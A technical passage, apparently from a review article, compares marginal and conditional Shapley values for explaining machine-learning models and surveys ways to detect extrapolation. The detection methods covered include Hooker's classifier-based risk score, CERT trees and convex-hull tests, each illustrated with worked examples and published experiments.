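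Frye and colleagues blame uncontrolled model behaviour away from the data, but the forest arguably behaves correctly here, because the spliced row is an outlier. Marginal values would have the same problem with a perfect outlier detector. Outlier detection is therefore an unusually hard task for them, and the error rates may not apply to other tasks. The test was also strict, since a random ranking would put the right five features on top only once in 15,504 tries. Marginal values did far better than that even at the highest noise level. And the conditional values came from the exact formula that generated the data, which nobody has for real data.

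Frye and colleagues also average Shapley values over labelled rows, using the probability the model assigns to the correct class. These global values add up to the average probability of the correct class minus a baseline that reflects class balance, so each can naturally be read as a feature's share of the model's accuracy, although marginal sampling can make a share negative.

They illustrate this with two features that could be the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, and an outcome that could be death. Severe cases get more treatment, so intensively treated patients die more often, although treatment slightly lowers the risk at any given severity. For instance, suppose that half of all patients are severe cases and that treatment matches severity 90% of the time. The risk of death is 20% for mild cases and 90% for severe ones, and intensive treatment lowers it by 10 percentage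 points. A model that knows these risks exactly gives the correct outcome an average probability of 0.694, which is 0.194 above the baseline:

| | Severity | Treatment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.217 | −0.023 | 0.194 |
| Conditional | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.194 |

A model without the treatment column would be slightly less accurate, although the negative number seems to mean that the column makes the model worse. The number is negative because treatment lowers the predicted risk while treated patients die more often, so the column's contribution usually moves the prediction away from the actual outcome. Extrapolation is not the cause, because this model is right about all four combinations of severity and treatment.

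The same thing happened with real data on abalone, a kind of shellfish, when a neural network used eight physical measurements to predict whether an animal was older than the median age. One feature had a large negative marginal value. Extrapolation could well have contributed, since seven of the measurements are tightly correlated weights and lengths, and the network had never seen an abalone with the weight of one animal and the shell of another. But the treatment example shows that a negative value can also arise without extrapolation, and the abalone experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

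Conditional values have a clear meaning when the model is very good. If the model's probabilities match the true ones, the conditional value function becomes

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = p(y \mid x_S),$$

the true probability of the outcome given only the features in $S$. Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use, where ten yes-or-no features about other drugs predicted whether a person had ever taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten features.

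This agreement supports the conditional approach if the aim is to learn which features are informative. It is less helpful to an analyst who wants to understand one model, because all sufficiently accurate models would have nearly the same conditional explanation.

### Dropping a feature as an intervention

The best-known defence of marginal values comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They rely on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a variable and setting it. Someone who sees a barometer fall can expect rain, but pushing the needle down by hand has no effect on the weather. Pearl writes $do(X = x)$ for setting $X$ to $x$. The argument has four premises:

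1. The explanation concerns the model and not the world. The model's inputs cause its output, since a computer calculates the output from them.
2. A person's actual features and the numbers that go into the model are separate variables. They are normally equal, but an analyst can change a number without changing the person.
3. To measure what some features contribute, the analyst sets those inputs to their values in the row being explained and leaves the other inputs alone.
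4. Setting an input by hand has no influence on the other inputs, so they keep their usual joint distribution.

It follows that the value of a set of features $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is the marginal value function. According to Janzing and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee did not need to assume independent features to arrive at it, because the supposed approximation was the right quantity all along. They wrote the paper partly to discourage other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

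Janzing and colleagues also object that the conditional value function can give credit to features that a model never uses. If $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the two features are always equal, $x_2$ gets half of the credit. This is consistent with Shapley's axiom that a player who adds nothing receives nothing. The axiom applies to the value function, which changes when $x_2$ joins because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. They think that an explanation should satisfy the axiom for the model itself, so that a feature receives no credit if changing it never changes the output.

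The dispute is mainly about premise 3, which treats an absent feature as one that somebody has replaced. The conditional side treats it as one that nobody has looked at yet. On that view, the known features provide information about the missing ones, and ignoring that information would be a mistake. Frye and colleagues accordingly describe conditional values as measuring the model's dependence on the information in a feature rather than on the feature's place in the formula.

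If we accept the premises, the prediction of 38 at (2, −2) is the third model's actual output for that input, not an error, and it can be worth knowing. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two thermometers in the same tank. As long as both work, the three models are interchangeable. If the second thermometer fails and reads 0 while the first reads 2, the model $x_1$ still predicts 2, but $10x_1 - 9x_2$ predicts 20. An engineer could have foreseen this problem from the marginal values of 20 and −18, but not from the conditional values of 1 and 1.

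Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, which is weaker than the argument. They fitted linear models to randomly chosen features from smartphone motion data, calculated Shapley values by both rules over 1,000 runs, and compared them with

$$\alpha_j\,\big(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\big),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. Marginal values came closer. But this formula is exactly what the marginal value function gives for a linear model, so the comparison assumes the conclusion. It measures how far conditional values are from marginal ones, not which of them is correct.

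### From the model to the world

Intervening on a model's input is easy to confuse with intervening on the world. The two look alike because causal inference uses the same kind of average. To estimate how the outcome would change if someone set $x_1$ to $v$ for everybody, statisticians calculate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_1 = v)\big] = \int \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_1 = v,\, X_{\text{rest}} = u\big]\,p(u)\,du.$$

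If the model's prediction replaces the expected outcome, the right-hand side is the PDP of $x_1$ at $v$. A PDP can therefore be read causally, but only if the other features account for everything that influences both $x_1$ and the outcome, and include no consequences of $x_1$. The causal reading also requires overlap, which means that the value $v$ has some chance of occurring with every combination $u$ of the other features.

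Overlap fails for the inputs at issue here. The data contain no retired children, so we cannot use them to estimate how retirement would affect a child's outcome. The PDP nevertheless includes such inputs in its average. Premise 1 avoids this problem by limiting the explanation to the model, which has an output for every input. But anyone who uses marginal values or PDPs to draw conclusions about the world needs the model's predictions to be accurate where there are no data.

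Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when changing a model's input does reveal a cause in the world. In general it doesn't. A model may predict more drownings when an analyst raises the figure for ice cream sales, but selling ice cream doesn't drown anyone. They prove that a feature has a non-zero average effect on the prediction exactly when it is a direct cause of the outcome, if four conditions hold:

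- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the features is a consequence of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the conditional probabilities of the outcome exactly.
- The independences in the data match the causal structure.

These conditions rule out the three-model example. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, no data can show which of them causes the outcome, and the outcome has no defined probability at (2, −2) for a model to reproduce. The third condition is also hard to meet in ordinary cases, because a model can score well on test data and still fail it in sparse regions.

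Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further than Janzing and colleagues and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the conditional value of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\big(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2\big).$$

With $\rho = 1$ and the input (2, 2), this equals 1 for all three models from the start of the section. Even if the model ignores $x_1$ ($\beta_1 = 0$), the feature still receives $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. Rozenfeld shows that the conditional values are the average of two causal explanations, one where $x_1$ influences $x_2$ and one where $x_2$ influences $x_1$, and concludes that they conflate correlation with causation.

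The algebra is right, but the two orders can be read more simply as an observer who learns $x_1$ first and an observer who learns $x_2$ first. Learning one feature changes what an observer expects of the other, even if neither causes the other. Rozenfeld's objection is therefore strong against presenting conditional values as causal effects, but it doesn't show that those values are wrong as a measure of information.

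### Loans, genes and body mass

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. It describes marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data, and tests one application suited to each.

For the model-centred case, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loan data to predict whether a borrower would default. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten features with their average values in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, because the conditional ranking shared the credit with correlated features that had little effect on the model.

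The test favours marginal values by design. Setting one column to its average while the others stay fixed is an intervention on the model's inputs, and for a linear model the marginal ranking lists the columns with the largest effects on the output first. A real applicant may not be able to change one column at a time, since paying off a loan could alter the number of accounts, the total debt and the monthly payments together. The ranking is therefore only a partial guide to what the applicant should do, even though it correctly describes how the model responds to each input.

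The data-centred case uses gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression whose penalty tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. When the lasso kept the wrong gene from a group, the conditional values still gave some credit to the right one, which a biologist could test.

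When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, whose added ridge penalty spreads the coefficients over correlated genes, the marginal ranking improved and was about as effective as the conditional ranking for the lasso. The ridge solution in the three-model example, where both rules gave 1 and 1, shows why. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants the credit spread over correlated features can therefore get much the same result from marginal values by choosing a different model.

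Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They explained it twice with conditional values, once with those four features and once with body mass index (BMI) added. BMI got credit even though the model never received it, because it is correlated with the features the model did receive, and the importance of the other features fell. This could help reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking correlations would also work.

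*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) also treats the two rules as measuring different quantities. In one simulation, the model is $2x_1 + x_3$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Global importance measures how much of the variation in the predictions each feature accounts for. The conditional importance is 2.72 for $x_1$ and 1.28 for $x_2$, while the marginal importance is 4 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. With 500 rows, the conditional estimate for $x_2$ was significant in all 60 repetitions. The marginal estimate was significant in 5% of them, as expected for a feature with no marginal importance.

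| | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does the output change if someone sets some inputs and leaves the others alone? | How does the expected prediction change as someone learns the features of a real case? |
| Feature that the model ignores | No credit | Credit if it is correlated with features the model uses |
| Models that agree on all real inputs | Can have different explanations | Have the same explanation |
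| What the calculation requires | The model's output for unrealistic inputs | The distribution of the missing features given the known ones |

Readers often can't tell which of these questions an explanation is about, because the results look the same. Every attribution method involves such choices, so Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting them.

### What remains of the extrapolation objection

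Even when the question is clearly stated, the answer may not be useful. Gnasso calls extrapolation under marginal sampling "a genuine cost" for analysts who want to know which features carry information. This drawback appears when the model is a fitted forest or network whose output away from the data is partly an accident of training. The simulation with $2x_1 + x_3$ doesn't demonstrate it, because the model there is a known formula that holds everywhere.

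Rozenfeld concedes that marginal values suffer from sparse data and poor extrapolation, but regards these as practical problems that analysts can often solve, at least partly, even for impossible combinations of features. More data would help with rare combinations, but not with one of Rozenfeld's own examples, a person under 16 with a driver's licence, if the law forbids licences at that age. A developer could make the model behave sensibly on such inputs, but would first have to decide what it should predict for a person who can't exist.

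Defenders of marginal values can reply that the values describe the model, whether or not it is accurate. This is a good answer to the complaint that 38 is a wrong prediction, but it doesn't explain why 38 should count as much in the average as the real prediction of 2. Another training run could replace the 38 with −5, and so change the explanation, while leaving every real prediction unchanged. An analyst who reports marginal values for dependent features therefore still needs to explain why the model's behaviour at the spliced inputs matters.

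There is sometimes a reason to test a model on unusual inputs. They may reach the model when a thermometer fails, a clerk mistypes a form, or an applicant changes one feature without changing the others, and the analyst wants to know what the model would do. A model may also follow a formula that holds beyond the data, as in the linear examples. A reason is hardest to find when the purpose is to explain a real patient's prediction and the input cannot occur, such as a sixteen-variable medical record that combines one patient's pregnancy with another's sex.

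Conditional Shapley values avoid unrealistic inputs but require estimates of the conditional distributions. In Gnasso's simulation, intervals that should have contained the true conditional importance 95% of the time did so only 77% of the time for $x_1$ and 70% for $x_2$, even though the estimator assumed the correct type of distribution. Compromises such as ManifoldShap keep interventions but restrict them to the data manifold.

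### An audit with fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice matters to people who use explanations at work. Their 37 participants, some professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on subjects such as credit, maternal health and payment fraud. Each case came with the model's risk score and either no explanation or a bar chart of Shapley values from one of eight variants. The participants decided whether the case was risky, then reported their confidence and whether the explanation was clear or confusing. They didn't know which variant they were seeing.

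Participants in the audit rated a fully independent variant clearest. This variant draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution, which breaks the dependence among the absent features as well as their dependence on the present ones. The odds of a "clear" rating were 1.52 times the average for this variant (standard error 0.19), 1.23 times for conditional values (0.14) and 1.18 times for ordinary marginal values (0.14). These errors are too large to firmly establish that the independent variant is clearer than the other two.

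Unrealistic inputs did not generally make explanations clearer. A variant that draws absent features uniformly from a box, regardless of how common each value is, scored only 0.79. The participants saw only bar charts, not the spliced inputs behind them, so their ratings could not reflect how realistic those inputs were.

Conditional explanations raised participants' confidence the most, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58 compared with no explanation. But none of the eight variants reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage people to trust a model more than they should.

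The explanations being compared were not equally accurate. To produce them within milliseconds, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a fast approximation for each variant. These approximations correctly identified the most important feature in 82% of cases for the fully independent variant and 80% for marginal values, but only 63% for conditional values. Participants who felt more confident with conditional explanations were therefore often looking at charts that ranked the wrong feature first.

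## Hooker's test for extrapolation

An analyst who wants to avoid or at least count unrealistic inputs needs a way to recognise them. Hooker proposed one in 2004, fifteen years before the paper with Mentch. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Giles Hooker* page lists a Stanford dissertation from the same year, *Diagnostics and Extrapolation in Machine Learning*. Jerome Friedman, who had introduced the PDP, supervised it.

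*Diagnosing extrapolation* proposes the method for several problems besides diagnostic tools that rely on a product distribution. An engineer who searches for the input with the best predicted outcome may end up in a region without data. The distribution of the inputs can drift over time, and a typing error can make an ordinary row unlike any other row.

### Real points against uniform points

Hooker treats extrapolation as a statistical test of whether a point comes from the data distribution or from a uniform distribution over the whole feature space. The uniform distribution is the null hypothesis, so a point counts as extrapolation unless the data are dense enough there to reject it. The score is the extrapolation risk,

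$$R(x) = \frac{f_U(x)}{f_U(x)+f_T(x)},$$

where $f_U$ is the uniform density and $f_T$ is the density of the training data, written $p$ in earlier sections. The score is near 0 where the data are much denser than the uniform distribution and near 1 where they are much sparser. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* counts a point as extrapolation if its score is above 0.5, which means that the uniform density is the higher of the two. This threshold is not a significance level and doesn't fix how often the test makes mistakes.

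The copula pair with correlation 0.9 is an easy case to calculate, because the uniform density is 1 everywhere on the unit square.

| Point | Data density | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| (0.9, 0.7) | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.0000009 | 0.999999 |

Shuffling one column of this pair also gives a uniform distribution over the square. If an analyst mixes equal numbers of real and shuffled rows, $R(x)$ is therefore the probability that a row at $x$ is shuffled. It exceeds 0.5 for 63% of the shuffled rows and 12% of the real ones. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* defends flagging such real rows as extrapolation, because caution is reasonable wherever the model had few examples to learn from.

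### Why a classifier can estimate the score

Nobody knows $f_T$ for real data, but the score doesn't require a separate estimate of it. Suppose an analyst labels the training rows "data", generates an equal number of uniform points and labels them "background". By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point at $x$ belongs to the background is

$$P(\text{background}\mid x) = \frac{\tfrac12 f_U(x)}{\tfrac12 f_U(x)+\tfrac12 f_T(x)} = R(x).$$

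A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart learns this probability. If its output at $x$ is $s$, the expected log loss there is

$$-R\log s-(1-R)\log(1-s),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $s = R$. Any algorithm that estimates class probabilities can therefore estimate extrapolation risk, including a random forest or a neural network. With $K$ background points for every real row, the odds $s/(1-s)$ come out $K$ times too high, and the analyst has to divide them by $K$ to recover $R$.

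The same relation between a classifier's odds and the ratio of two densities is useful beyond extrapolation. Statisticians use the ratio to compare samples and to correct for shifts in a distribution. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*, credit the relation to a 1998 paper.

### Trees with an exact background

Uniform points are easy to generate but cover a space with many features sparsely. Splitting the range of each of ten features in half gives 1,024 cells, so a background of 1,000 points averages about one per cell. By chance, some cells get three points and many get none, and a classifier may fit this random variation as if it were a real difference between the data and the background.

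Hooker solved this by modifying a classification tree so that it needs no background sample. A tree divides the space into boxes, and the expected number of uniform points in a box depends only on its volume. These modified trees are known as CERT. Munson and Kegelmeyer (2012), in *Estimating Extrapolation Risk in Supervised Machine Learning*, expand the acronym as "confidence and extrapolation risk trees" in one set of slides, but use "representation" instead of "risk" in two others. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* also uses "representation", so that is probably the original word.

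The algorithm works as follows for $n$ training rows:

1. Choose a box $B$ that contains the data. Its sides can be the observed range of each feature or limits set by someone who knows the subject.
2. Start with the whole box as a single region, with $n$ real rows and $n$ expected background points.
3. For every possible split of a region into two smaller boxes, count the real rows in each and calculate the expected background, $n\cdot\mathrm{vol}(A)/\mathrm{vol}(B)$ for a box $A$.
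4. Make the split that best separates real rows from background, according to a standard measure of impurity. Hooker used the Gini index, and Munson and Kegelmeyer describe the same step with entropy.
5. Repeat this within the new boxes, then prune splits that contribute too little.
6. Score each final box, or leaf, by the background's share of its points:

$$\hat R(A) = \frac{n\,\mathrm{vol}(A)/\mathrm{vol}(B)}{n\,\mathrm{vol}(A)/\mathrm{vol}(B) + n_A},$$

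where $n_A$ is the number of real rows in the leaf. The formula for the expected background in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* has $n_A$ in place of $n$. This must be a slip, since the score would then depend only on the leaf's volume and not on the data.

Here is a tree with three leaves for 1,000 rows:

| Real rows | Share of the volume | Expected background | $\hat R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
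| 600 | 5% | 50 | 50/650 = 0.08 |
| 398 | 55% | 550 | 550/948 = 0.58 |
| 2 | 40% | 400 | 400/402 = 0.995 |

Dividing a leaf's share of the rows by its share of the volume gives the data density relative to the uniform density. For the first leaf this is 0.6/0.05 = 12, and the score is 1/(1 + 12). *Density Estimation Trees in High Energy Physics* (2015) estimates density directly from the same ratio of count to volume. CERT can therefore be read as a density estimate, although it chooses its splits by classification.

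Trees split on one feature at a time, which makes the copula pair difficult. Each feature is uniform on its own, so any first split leaves about as many real rows as background points on each side and appears useless, but it can make the next split informative. After a split at $x_1 = 0.5$, the left half has about 500 rows and 500 background points. A further split at $x_2 = 0.5$ puts about 428 of those rows in the bottom quarter and 72 in the top one, with 250 background points in each, and the scores become 0.37 and 0.78. A tree that stopped because the first split looked useless would score every point 0.5, which is a good reason to grow a large tree first and prune it afterwards.

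According to *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Hooker found that the exact background gave a much lower misclassification rate than a sampled one. The comparison used classification trees, and it is unclear whether sampling would increase the error of other algorithms as much. Most of them could not use an exact background anyway, because it requires regions whose volume is easy to calculate.

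An analyst can use the finished tree with any method that changes inputs. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* recommends checking each row before and after the change, then making the change smaller or dropping the row if either version is an extrapolation. Hooker's later weighted functional ANOVA keeps such inputs but gives them little weight.

### A hundred trees

Small changes in the data can move a tree's splits, and the score jumps at the edge of every box. Munson and Kegelmeyer, at Sandia National Laboratories, reduced both problems by bagging. They trained 100 CERT trees, each on a random sample of the real rows, and averaged the scores. Bagging was not certain to help, because it works by reducing variance and the exact background has none.

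They tested the idea on simulated data with two features, for which the true $R$ is known. Each dataset came from a random mixture of one to four normal distributions, with 250 points from each distribution. There were ten mixtures for each number of distributions. The 100 trees were more accurate than a single tree on all 40 datasets. On average, the typical error in $R$ fell from 0.17 to 0.10.

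Pruning was necessary even with 100 trees, although ordinary random forests usually do without it. On one dataset of 750 points, the average error was 0.095 with pruned trees and 0.207 with unpruned ones. This is probably because an unpruned tree keeps splitting until each row has its own tiny box, then classifies the gaps between boxes as extrapolation, even in the middle of the data.

### A missing news topic

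Most classifiers already output a confidence score, so using it requires no extra computation. Munson and Kegelmeyer compared this built-in signal with their separate risk model in two experiments. For a forest, they measured confidence as the gap between the vote shares of the top two classes, and the built-in risk is one minus this gap. If 65 of 100 trees vote for one class and 35 for another, the gap is 0.30 and the risk is 0.70. A unanimous vote gives a risk of 0.

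The first experiment used 22,926 articles from *The New York Times*, each represented by nine numbers that statistically summarized its words. Nearly all were regional news or paid death notices, and 2.4% were about real estate. Munson and Kegelmeyer trained on half of the articles, excluding those about real estate, then checked whether high risk scores picked out the real estate articles in the other half.

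The bagged CERT trees did this fairly well, but the classifier's own confidence did worse than random guessing. Munson and Kegelmeyer traced the failure to the third of the nine features, which is important for recognising real estate articles. The classifier did not use this feature, presumably because it was little help in telling regional news from death notices. CERT did use it, because CERT works without the topic labels and has to describe where the data lie in all nine features.

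The confidence scores were uninformative because the classifier ignored that feature. For them to be worse than chance, the classifier must also have been more confident about real estate articles than about most others. The other features of these articles probably placed them far from the boundary between the two known topics, where the trees agree.

A model's confidence can also fail to reveal extrapolation in explanations. If the model ignores a feature, shuffling that feature cannot change the model's confidence, however strange the new rows are. $R$ still flags these rows because it depends only on the data, even though they cannot affect the feature's importance score. A high $R$ means that the data provide little support for a prediction, but the prediction may still be correct.

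Another Sandia group had a classifier that was accurate overall but had trouble with rare anomalies. Munson and Kegelmeyer fitted a CERT forest to a large unlabelled collection of the group's data, with roughly 100 features, and looked at cases where the risk was high but the classifier was confident. Of the 75 cases checked, 70 were outliers that needed a human analyst. Munson and Kegelmeyer call this evidence anecdotal, and they don't report how many outliers a check of low-risk cases would have found. The group did start using separate models for classification and outlier detection.

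### Malware from the following year

In the second experiment, the classifier's own confidence was the better signal. Munson and Kegelmeyer trained a classifier to recognise malware among Windows program files, using 18,588 files from 2010 with 120 features each, and tested it on 16,432 files from 2011. The share of malware had risen from 44.8% to 79.3%, so the distribution had changed. This time they judged each risk score by how well it picked out the files the classifier got wrong.

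They hypothesize that most of the errors came from overlap between the two classes, not from unusual files. Suppose that 60% of the training files with certain features are malware. Even the best possible classifier is then wrong about 40% of such files. The trees will probably split their votes, so the built-in risk is high, but $R$ can be close to 0 because the training data contain plenty of these files.

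The news experiment tested how well new inputs could be detected, while the malware experiment tested how well wrong predictions could be detected. The news result is more relevant to an analyst checking shuffled or spliced inputs, who mainly needs to know whether they are new. A user deciding whether to trust a prediction needs to know both whether the input is new and whether the prediction is likely to be wrong. Munson and Kegelmeyer suggest calling a prediction risky if either score is high, but this rule also combines the false alarms of both scores. Munson's later report, *Builtin vs. auxiliary detection of extrapolation risk* (2013), compared two built-in methods with two separate risk models on simulated and real data. The separate models were more reliable, but the report still recommends combining the two approaches.

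Class overlap may not fully explain the malware result, because Munson and Kegelmeyer also found that CERT sometimes stops splitting too early and gives low scores to empty space. This becomes more likely as the number of features grows, and the malware data had 120 features.

### The choice of box

The uniform density is one divided by the volume of the box, so a larger box lowers every score. In the example with three leaves, doubling the width of the box in both features divides each leaf's share of the volume by four. The score of the leaf with 398 rows then falls from 0.58 to 0.26, which changes the verdict from extrapolation to safe, although the data and the leaf are the same.

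A single typing error can have this effect if the observed ranges set the bounds of the box. An age of 999 in a column that otherwise runs from 0 to 99 makes the box about ten times as wide, which lowers a score of 0.9 elsewhere in the box to 0.47. With 20 features, doubling every range divides the uniform density by about a million and would lower a score of 0.999 to 0.001.

The score also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose incomes range from \$1,000 to \$1,000,000 and 5% of people earn less than \$10,000. A uniform distribution over dollars puts 0.9% of its points below \$10,000, while one over the logarithm of income puts a third of them there. A leaf covering incomes below \$10,000 therefore scores 0.15 on the dollar scale and 0.87 on the logarithmic scale. Neither scale is wrong, so the analyst has to decide which differences in income should count as equally large.

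Points outside the box have a uniform density of zero, and the formula is undefined if the data density there is also zero. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* suggests setting the score to 1 for points outside the range of the data.

An advantage of the uniform reference is that splitting on uniform noise gains nothing, because the noise has the same distribution in the data and the background. When Munson and Kegelmeyer added nine columns of uniform noise to the news data, the CERT forest made little use of them. The forest would be more likely to split on bell-shaped noise, because the data would be denser than the background in the middle of the noise's range.

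### Twenty features

A leaf that is half as wide as the box in each of 20 features has less than a millionth of its volume. With 1,000 rows, its expected background is

$$1000 \times (1/2)^{20} \approx 0.001,$$

so a single real row gives it a score of 0.001, which looks almost perfectly safe. But the leaf still covers half the range of every feature, and an input can be in the opposite corner from that one row and receive the same score.

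Splitting such a leaf further does little to improve the tree. Munson and Kegelmeyer illustrate the problem with regions where the expected background is only about 0.3 points. Suppose such a region has 100 rows, all in one tenth of its volume. Cutting off the empty nine tenths would separate just 0.27 background points from the rows. This hardly improves the classification, so the algorithm may not make the split, or may prune it away. The empty part then keeps a score of 0.003, when it should be close to 1.

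A possible remedy is to give the background more weight. *Anomaly Detection Trees* describes a similar algorithm that, like CERT, uses an exact density for outliers instead of sampling them, and adjusts its sensitivity by changing the assumed share of outliers. If a CERT tree counted a million background points per 1,000 rows, the expected number in the empty region would be 270, enough to make the region well worth cutting off. More weight also makes the tree cut closer around individual rows, so it needs more careful pruning.

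*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) trains an anomaly detector against uniform points, as Hooker's method does in its sampled form, and treats high dimensions as an advantage. Normal data fill such a small part of a high-dimensional space that few uniform points land among them, so nearly all of those points are correctly labeled as background. However, background points that are far from the data give a classifier very little information about where the data end.

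*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) uses two normal distributions that barely overlap to show that if a classifier can separate the two samples perfectly, its estimated slope goes to infinity, although the correct slope is finite. In Hooker's setting, the estimated $R$ would then jump from 0 to 1 somewhere in the gap between the real rows and the background, and many shuffled inputs could lie in that gap. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) finds that classifiers usually estimate the ratio well if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, is below about 20. Above that, their estimates are often severely inaccurate, and increasing the sample size exponentially reduces the error only linearly. For 20 uniform features linked by a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the divergence from the uniform distribution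 is already 20.4.

An exact background removes the error from sampling uniform points, but not the error from having too few real rows. Liu and Guo prove that the error of their boosted trees, which estimate the logarithm of a density ratio, shrinks roughly as

$$N^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

where $N$ is the size of each sample, $d$ the number of features and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the function. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the error takes four times as many rows for two features and about 2,000 times as many for 20. The proof also assumes that neither distribution has a region to itself. Data that lie exactly on a manifold violate this, since the uniform distribution covers all the space around it.

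Even perfect knowledge of $R$ would not solve the problem, because the uniform density is so low in high dimensions that unusual points can still get low scores. The earlier example had ten standard normal features, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, in a box from −3.2 to 3.2 on each side. There, the true score is above 0.5 only if the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ is above 37. Real rows average 10 and almost never reach 37. Rows with one shuffled column average 26, which fewer than one real row in 200 exceeds, yet the score at 26 is only about 0.004. About four in five shuffled rows would therefore pass as safe. Half-and-half splices of two rows average 55, where the score is above 0.999.

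The test thus detects the large violations that Shapley splices create but misses most of those from shuffling a single column. It compares how typical a row is of the data with how typical it is of points scattered evenly over a ten-dimensional box, and a row with one implausible value is still far more typical of the data.

An analyst can make the test more useful by changing the reference distribution. *Classifier-Adjusted Density Estimation for Anomaly Detection and One-Class Classification* (Friedland, Gentzel and Jensen, 2014) combines a classifier with a naive density estimate in place of a complicated one. For permutation importance, a natural reference is the shuffled data. The classifier learns to tell real rows from shuffled ones, and the score no longer depends on a box or on the scale of any feature. In the ten-feature example, a shuffled row with a $D^2$ of 26, of which 17 comes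 from the misfit of the shuffled value, would typically score about 0.999 instead of 0.004. But the analyst would need a new classifier for every column and would lose the exact background, because no simple formula gives the expected number of shuffled rows in a box.

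## Other ways to detect extrapolation

Hooker's score depends on the box that the analyst draws around the data. Other detectors compare an input with the training rows, or compare the predictions of several models. As a test case, suppose that 1,000 training rows have two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, and that shuffling produces the input (1.5, −1.5).

### Ranges and convex hulls

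A range check accepts an input if

$$\min_i x_{ij} \le x_j \le \max_i x_{ij} \quad\text{for every feature } j.$$

A range check on each feature catches only values that are extreme on their own. In 1,000 rows each feature runs from about −3.2 to 3.2, so (1.5, −1.5) passes easily. The prediction profiler in JMP, a statistics program from SAS, lets users drag a slider for each feature and watch the prediction change. By default it limits each slider to the range of the data. Its developers, Lancaster, Ash and Gotwalt, explain in a talk that such limits make it hard to tell when a user has moved far outside the correlation structure of the data.

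The convex hull test looks for weights $w_i$ that make the input an average of the training rows:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i = x, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The input (1.5, −1.5) fails this test because even the most extreme of 1,000 rows is typically less than half as far from the diagonal. Computing the hull is impractical with more than eight or nine features, but King and Zeng (2006) showed in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that linear programming can search for the weights directly in seconds.

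They applied the test to political data covering 5,814 country-years. They switched every autocracy to a full democracy and vice versa, and left the other variables unchanged, much as a PDP does. Only 28.4% of the resulting inputs were inside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, while Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside, because no autocracy in the data resembled Canada in other respects.

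In a wide table or image collection, almost every real row is outside the hull, so the distance to the hull is more informative than whether a row is inside it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 units from a hull with a diameter of 13,621.

### Distance and the choice of model

King and Zeng also proved a link between distance from the data and dependence on the chosen model. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be two models that fit about equally well around a well-populated location $X^*$, and suppose that their slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$. Each model's prediction can then change by at most its steepest slope times the distance from $X^*$, so

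$$\|g_1(x)-g_2(x)\| \le (L_1+L_2)\,\|x-X^*\| + \|g_1(X^*)-g_2(X^*)\|.$$

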